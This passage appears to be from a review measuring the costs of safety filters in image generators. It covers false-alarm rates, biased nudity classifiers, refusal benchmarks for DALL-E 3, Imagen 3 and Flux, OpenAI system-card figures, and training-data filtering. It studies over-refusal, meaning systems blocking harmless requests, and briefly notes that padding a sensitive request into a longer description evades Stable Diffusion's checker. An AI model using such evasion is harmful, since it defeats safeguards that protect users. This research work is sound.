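Each concept has its own threshold $\tau_k$. The adjustment $\delta$ is normally zero, but it becomes positive when the image is close to one of several "special care" concepts, which makes the checker stricter. When the checker flags an image, the user receives a black one instead, as *DiffGuard* (2024) describes.

The developers published the 17 vectors but not the words they represent. According to Carvajal Reyes and colleagues, the concepts are all sexual, so the checker is not designed to catch gore. It can also miss nudity because a single vector summarises the whole picture. *DiffGuard* explains that an attacker can hide the sensitive part of a request in a longer description, which lowers the similarity to every unsafe concept.

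*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three image classifiers with human judgement on 400 generated pictures. Agreement with the human labels was 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's checker, 73.5% for a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion, and 89.2% for a service called Moderation API. A checker with only 59% agreement would be a poor basis for blocking pictures. These figures combine false alarms and misses, and an operator needs to know each rate separately.

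Results on photographs may not carry over to generated pictures. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark of 10,000 human-labelled images, found that AI-generated pictures tend to be noisier and more complex than real ones and differ in content.

False alarms are more common for some subjects than for others. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes from the WikiArt collection. Two of them wrongly flagged works showing women significantly more often than works showing men. The three classifiers had 81 false alarms in common, and some artistic styles triggered alarms more often than others. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) also cautions that such detectors tend to flag more pictures of women than of men as sexually suggestive.

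Newer filters still have trouble with art. *MONET* (2026) applied three of them to a large collection of training images. In one group of images that the Bumble filter scored, most were mildly unsafe or safe, and the nudity was typically in sculptures and paintings. The Falcon filter rejected many pictures that were not clearly unsafe.

Some of the unevenness comes from the policy itself. The image policy in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) treats exposed female nipples as a violation but does not mention male ones, so even a perfect classifier would flag more pictures of women. It also flags severe skin conditions and internal organs as disturbing, but separately exempts medical and educational images. A picture for a dermatology textbook is therefore allowed only if the classifier recognises its purpose, which may be impossible from the picture alone.

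### What false alarms cost under each response

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are unsafe, and that a checker detects 90% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Unsafe | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

About 85% of the blocked pictures are harmless, although the checker is right about 95% of the time. If $\pi$ is the share of unsafe requests, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $d$ the detection rate, the harmless share of blocked pictures is

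$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,a}{(1-\pi)\,a+\pi d}$$

The harmless share of blocked pictures falls to a third if 10% of requests are unsafe, because the checker then blocks 450 harmless and 900 unsafe pictures. A checker that is tolerable on a site under constant attack could therefore be a nuisance on one with few malicious users. When unsafe requests are less common, cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce the harmless share from 85% to 52%, whereas catching every unsafe picture would reduce it only to 83%.

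The table below shows what harmless users would lose if every method made the same errors as this checker. The times come from the experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

| Response | The 495 harmless requests with a false alarm | The other 9,405 harmless requests | Effect on computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the finished picture | No picture | No change | One classifier run per picture |
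| Stop at step 15 | No picture, but a quicker refusal | No change | Saves about 4% |
| Repair with GuardPaint | A partly repainted picture after about 15 extra seconds | A short delay for the audit | Adds about 2.4 hours |
| Steer with CLIP | An altered picture | A delay of up to 2.7 seconds | Adds up to 7.5 hours |

The safety tax of a checker falls entirely on the people it refuses by mistake. Steering gives those people an image, which may be almost as good as the one they wanted, but it makes everyone wait longer. Early stopping appears to be the only response that saves money, though about 85% of the saving comes from refusing harmless requests.

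The table probably underestimates how many harmless pictures steering would alter. A checker tests each picture once, while a steering method may test it at each of 50 steps, and one false alarm is enough to alter the result. If errors at different steps were independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per step would affect 92% of harmless pictures. But the estimates at neighbouring steps are similar, so the errors overlap and the true figure would be lower. It would still be more than 495 pictures unless exactly the same ones raised a false alarm at every step.

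## Observations of released models and commercial services

How often a commercial service refuses harmless requests depends on filters that outsiders can't inspect and on policies that differ between companies. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this by sending harmless and harmful prompts to five systems and counting how many were refused. They treated an error message, a written refusal or a blacked-out picture as a refusal.

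### Refusals in five systems

OVERT is a benchmark of 4,600 benign prompts that look risky, in nine categories that include privacy, copyright, sexual content and violence. One prompt is a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The main test used 1,800 prompts, 200 per category. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote a harmful version of each, and 1,785 of these versions passed checks.

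A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if it was a refusal or an image that at least two of three vision-language models classified as harmless. The researchers tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 twice, once through the API and once on the ChatGPT website, where they used only 100 prompts per category. They also tested Google's Imagen 3, Black Forest Labs' Flux 1.1 Pro, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which ran with the standard safety checker.

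| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between refusals of benign prompts and safe responses to harmful ones, and they describe the trade-off as fundamental. The five averages in the table have a rank correlation of 0.7, so the higher figure must come from results broken down by category. Nearly every service refuses many prompts, both benign and harmful, in some categories, such as sexual content. This raises the correlation even if safer services do not refuse more benign prompts overall.

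Without Stable Diffusion 3.5, which refuses almost nothing, the rank correlation among the other four averages is only 0.4. DALL-E 3's API refused fewer benign prompts and gave more safe responses than Imagen 3 or Flux. Services can therefore differ in how well they tell harmless requests from harmful ones, as well as in how strict they are.

The two rows for DALL-E 3 are the most informative comparison, since the generator has the same name in both but the refusal rate for benign prompts differs by 33 percentage points. Damage to the model's weights is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website applies stricter filtering. The chat model could also be a cause, since OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists ChatGPT's own refusals as a separate layer of protection.

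### Differences between filters

The next table gives the share of prompts refused in five of the nine categories, with the benign prompts first and their harmful twins second.

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, website | Flux 1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36% / 59% | 8% / 55% | 88% / 93% | 15% / 10% |
| Copyright | 10% / 15% | 6% / 35% | 47% / 72% | 3% / 12% |
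| Sexual content | 68% / 100% | 34% / 99% | 37% / 100% | 62% / 100% |
| Illegal activities | 48% / 59% | 43% / 49% | 74% / 67% | 73% / 58% |
| Violence | 33% / 60% | 15% / 54% | 34% / 69% | 87% / 97% |

According to Cheng and colleagues, Flux relies on a checker that examines the finished picture, and its results fit this description. Flux refused most benign prompts about violence, which may well produce violent-looking pictures, but let through nearly all the harmful prompts about privacy and copyright. A picture of somebody's home address or a company's logo does not look dangerous.

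DALL-E 3's API combines a text filter based on a language model with an image filter. It was much better at separating harmful prompts from benign ones in the privacy and copyright categories, where harm depends on context. Imagen 3 also filters both text and images, but it refused twice as many benign prompts about sexual content as DALL-E 3's API did, so the type of filter alone doesn't determine how many benign prompts a service refuses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Google and OpenAI have different policies.

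Stable Diffusion's checker looks mainly for sexual content. It refused 7.5% of benign and 16.5% of harmful prompts in the sexual category, and very few in any other. Many of the model's safe responses were harmless images rather than refusals. For example, the checker refused 1.5% of the harmful prompts about unethical and unsafe actions, but 41.7% of the responses to those prompts were safe.

For illegal activities, Flux and the DALL-E 3 website refused benign prompts more often than harmful ones. In one pair, the service refused a benign prompt for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but accepted the harmful counterpart, which described smugglers charting such routes on a map in a dimly lit warehouse. This is likely because the second picture shows only people standing around a map.

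With 100 prompts of each kind, the difference for the website could be chance, but the difference for Flux is about three standard errors. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two refusal mechanisms may have critical flaws. The labels are also open to doubt, because the warehouse scene in the example could come from any crime film and many policies would allow both pictures.

### Rewriting prompts to avoid refusals

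Earlier experiments rewrote risky prompts to make them safe, but Cheng and colleagues tested whether rewording a harmless prompt would get it past the filters. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite the harmless prompts in two categories, sexual content and illegal activities, with instructions to preserve their meaning. Human judges found that the meaning was preserved in 66.2% of the rewrites for sexual content and 44.0% for illegal activities.

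The rewrites either added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, which generally kept the prompt's meaning, or replaced sensitive words with neutral ones, which often lost it. For example, if a vague euphemism replaces "pornography", the filter may accept the prompt, but the user no longer gets what they asked for.

Refusals fell, in some cases almost to zero, but an accepted prompt is no use to the user if rewriting has removed its original meaning. The last column of the table estimates the share of prompts that were both accepted and faithful after rewriting, assuming that acceptance and faithfulness are independent.

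| Category and system | Refused before | Refused after | Accepted before | Accepted and faithful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 50.5% | 32% | 33% |
| Sexual content, DALL-E 3 website | 36.5% | 7.0% | 64% | 62% |
| Sexual content, Flux 1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 41.9% | 38% | 38% |
| Illegal activities, Imagen 3 | 48.0% | 2.0% | 52% | 43% |
| Illegal activities, DALL-E 3 website | 74.0% | 3.0% | 26% | 43% |
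| Illegal activities, Flux 1.1 Pro | 72.5% | 46.0% | 28% | 24% |

By this estimate, rewriting clearly helped in only one case out of six. The true figures may be even lower, because a faithful rewrite is more likely to contain the words that triggered the refusal. An operator could do better by rewriting only the prompts that a filter has refused.

OVERT's prompts look as if they need correction, so they are a much harder test for rewriting than the COCO captions that SPOT and VALOR mostly left unchanged. The rewriting model and its instructions also differed, so the result doesn't show how SPOT or VALOR would perform on these prompts.

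### The choice of prompts and policies

OVERT's refusal rates are for borderline prompts, not ordinary requests. To find such prompts, the researchers submitted each candidate eight times to Chameleon-7B, an openly released model that handles both text and images, and kept only those it refused often enough. The collection therefore favours the cues that make Chameleon refuse, so a service whose filters react to similar cues will look worse than one whose filters make different mistakes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the selection and argue that this bias doesn't affect the other models.

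The prompts are also synthetic. Gemini adapted most of them from harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse, and wrote the rest from templates. They may be less varied than what people actually type, and some are odd, such as a request for a Buddhist monk trying to walk through a brick wall. Gemini also labeled which prompts were benign. When people checked a sample of 100 prompts per category, they agreed with at least 92% of the "benign" labels in each.

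Even a benign prompt can produce a harmful picture. The three vision-language models classified as harmful 10.8% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's responses to the benign prompts, and 22% of those in the copyright category. A service that checked its finished pictures and withheld a tenth of them might be withholding only harmful ones. This could account for part of the 18.5% that DALL-E 3's API refused, but for a much smaller share of the 51.7% that the website refused.

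A refusal can also be correct under a company's own rules. Cheng and colleagues treat the educational use of copyrighted material as fair but note that some providers may prefer to refuse it anyway. OpenAI designed its DALL-E models to avoid all images of public figures. Anyone who wanted a harmless portrait of a politician would still have gone without one, but because of the policy rather than a filter error, so a new classifier would not have helped.

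### Paired figures from OpenAI

The systems in OVERT date from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports both unsafe outputs and wrongful refusals for a newer system, the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. This generator is part of the same model that writes the text.

A request passes through three main layers, none of which alters a picture. The chat model can decline to start the image generator. Text and image classifiers can then block the prompt. After generation, other classifiers look for child sexual abuse material, and the picture is also checked by a model trained to apply OpenAI's content policies, called a "reasoning monitor".

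OpenAI ran its tests with and without the chat model's refusals. The table shows the published scores converted to error rates. "Filters" means prompt and output blocking combined.

| Test requests | Layers in use | Unsafe output | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, written by people | Filters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Adversarial, written by people | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
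| Synthetic | Filters | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Synthetic | Filters and chat model | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | Filters | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Based on real-world use | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

This is close to a controlled experiment, because only one layer changed while the image generator and the requests stayed the same. On the requests written by people, adding the chat model's refusals lowered the unsafe rate by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.5. On the synthetic requests, the changes were 0.6 and 6.9 points. Once the filters are in place, a further layer mostly stops unsafe requests that the filters would have caught anyway, but it also refuses harmless requests that they would have allowed.

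The increase in refusals varied by type of content. For violent, abusive or hateful images, the chat model raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5% on the human-written requests and lowered unsafe output from 8.6% to 4.8%. For erotic content, wrongful refusals rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic or fictional pictures but tries to prevent photorealistic gore in some contexts. It admits that this line is difficult to draw, and the chat model has to draw it before any picture exists.

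Wrongful refusals were about twenty times as common on the human-written adversarial set as on the real-use set. People who make horror art or medical illustrations may see a refusal rate closer to the adversarial one, while most other users may see one closer to the real-use rate. Unsafe output, however, was more common on the real-use set than on the adversarial sets. This is harder to explain, and OpenAI does not discuss it.

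According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that volume, a 0.7% rate of wrongful refusals would block about 28 million requests a week. The 0.7% rate comes from an older model and from prompts chosen to cover the safety categories, so the 28 million figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate.

Some losses are deliberate. At launch, OpenAI refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist and did not let users edit photographs of children. It uses a classifier to detect children in uploaded photographs, and tuned it to label doubtful cases as "child". In a test on almost 4,000 images, the classifier detected 97% of the photorealistic children, but one in five of the images it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else. Adults who look young could therefore lose the ability to edit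 their own photographs.

OpenAI also began to allow pictures of adult public figures, who can opt out, and became more permissive about borderline violence. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the company's head of model behaviour described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach. Such a policy change can reduce the safety tax immediately without any technical progress, so services tested at different times are hard to compare.

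### Screening in the 2026 models

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes similar layers but also reports how much each one contributes. OpenAI generated images from adversarial prompts and used the consensus of ten judgements by a grading model to identify those that broke the rules. It then checked which layers would have caught them. In thinking mode, the system reasons and can search the web before it generates an image.

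| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Undetected unsafe pictures, share of all | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In instant mode, the prompt check alone would have caught 529 of the 685 pictures, but the image check missed only 60 of those. OpenAI does not report how many harmless prompts the prompt check blocks, so it is unclear whether catching those 60 justifies using it.

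Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images because OpenAI trained the model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. This resembles prompt rewriting, but the behavior is trained into the model. The remaining violations were harder to detect, and the final unsafe rate was almost the same in both modes. The model may also alter some harmless requests, but OpenAI does not report how often this happens.

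The main safety score counts a picture as a success if it broke no rule or if the system blocked it. A harmless picture blocked by mistake would therefore also count as a success.

In September 2026, OpenAI replaced Images 2.0 with a newer version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) compares two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on one set of adversarial prompts.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
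|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

Both new models blocked fewer requests and returned more safe pictures. These differences are statistically significant, but the differences in unsafe pictures are not, so OpenAI may have made the system less restrictive without making it less safe. However, all the prompts were attempts to obtain forbidden pictures, so the table doesn't show whether people with harmless requests benefited.

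The response also depended on the kind of content. Sunburst blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 11.9% of the hateful ones, and it returned a safe picture for 87.7% of the hateful prompts. The system thus acts mainly as a filter for sexual requests, while in most other categories users usually receive a picture. OpenAI does not measure how closely that picture matches the harmless part of the request.

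Neither 2026 card gives the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly blocks, although the 2025 addendum did. Some of the public evidence on wrongful blocking by the newer models comes from user complaints. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the API for gpt-image-2 blocked a picture of two women in leotards leading a goth aerobics class. The block came at the output stage, under the category "sexual". According to the user, this happened even on the API's low moderation setting, while ChatGPT always accepted such requests.

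OVERT found the opposite for DALL-E 3, whose website was stricter than its API. One complaint doesn't establish a rate, and nobody outside the company saw the blocked picture, so the checker may have been right. The case still illustrates a problem with blocking at the output stage, because a user can't tell whether the prompt, the generator or the checker is to blame.

### Filtered training data

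Outsiders know even less about what a company removes before training. OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful and sensitive material in the training data for Images 2.5, but it does not say how much they remove or how the removal affects harmless pictures.

Researchers can at least compare versions of released models. In tests by Meng and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, was somewhat safer than version 1.4 and had a slightly better FID and CLIP score. But the two versions also differ in their text encoder and training, so the comparison can't isolate filtering's contribution to the safety gain. Other improvements could also have offset a loss of quality from filtering.

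In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested open models released between 2022 and 2026 and found that newer ones tend to produce unsafe images more often. The rate of self-harm images rose steeply, while the rate of nudity stayed relatively stable. Developers may have filtered nudity from their training data and paid less attention to other harms. Newer models also follow prompts better and produce more realistic images, which could raise the unsafe rate even if the training data had not changed.

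To isolate the effect of the data, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven versions of a dataset. A classifier had labelled 96,000 of the dataset's 7.94 million images (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers varied this share by removing or repeating the unsafe images, and also varied the dataset's size. They tested each model on 1,000 safe and 9,000 adversarial prompts. ImageReward in the table is a model's prediction of human preference, where higher is better.

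| Training images | Share unsafe | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, safe prompts | FID | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 28.1 | −1.226 |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 27.9 | −1.191 |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% | 28.0 | −1.189 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 27.7 | −1.214 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 23.8% | 0.6% | 26.3 | −1.215 |
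| 1 million | 9.6% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 26.8 | −1.208 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 26.0% | 1.4% | 26.5 | −1.209 |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output, but only on the adversarial prompts. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The first dataset with 1.2% unsafe images and the 1-million dataset with 9.6% contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, yet training on the 9.6% dataset led to clearly more unsafe output. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but a similar pattern. The training data had the strongest effect on sexual content and nudity, while hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation with it.

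Friedrich and colleagues conclude that filtering has effectively no safety tax, because FID, CLIP score and ImageReward hardly changed. If so, at least one built-in defence does not measurably worsen harmless pictures. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on safety. The model trained on 100,000 images had a better FID than the one trained on 7.94 million, although a separate measure suggested that its pictures were less varied. Since FID did not worsen when the training data was cut eightyfold, it might not worsen if filtering made the model lose a few subjects either.

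The experiment also removed very little data. The classifier flagged 1.2% of the images, all of which came from other image generators. A strict filter on a web collection may remove many harmless pictures of people, swimwear or art along with the pornography, and a model can't learn to draw what rarely appears in its training data. The experiment did not use TIFA or test human anatomy, so its result doesn't show what happens when a filter flags many harmless images.

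After every flagged image was removed, 18.3% of outputs on adversarial prompts were still unsafe. Some of this unsafe output depended on the text encoder, which developers usually take from an earlier project with its own web data. Across all 10,000 test prompts, the unsafe rate after filtering was 16.6% with the standard encoder, 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with Safe-CLIP. Safe-CLIP gave nearly the same image quality as CLIP, whereas Yousaf and colleagues measured a large loss on TIFA when they used Safe-CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A plausible explanation is that a model trained with Safe-CLIP from the start can adapt to it, but the two teams used different measures of quality.

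Later training can undo much of the gain from filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive images, none of which the classifier had labelled unsafe. Unsafe output rose by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points, and for the model trained without any flagged images it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Commercial developers commonly fine-tune their models this way, so a company that filters its training data carefully may still release a model that needs other defences.
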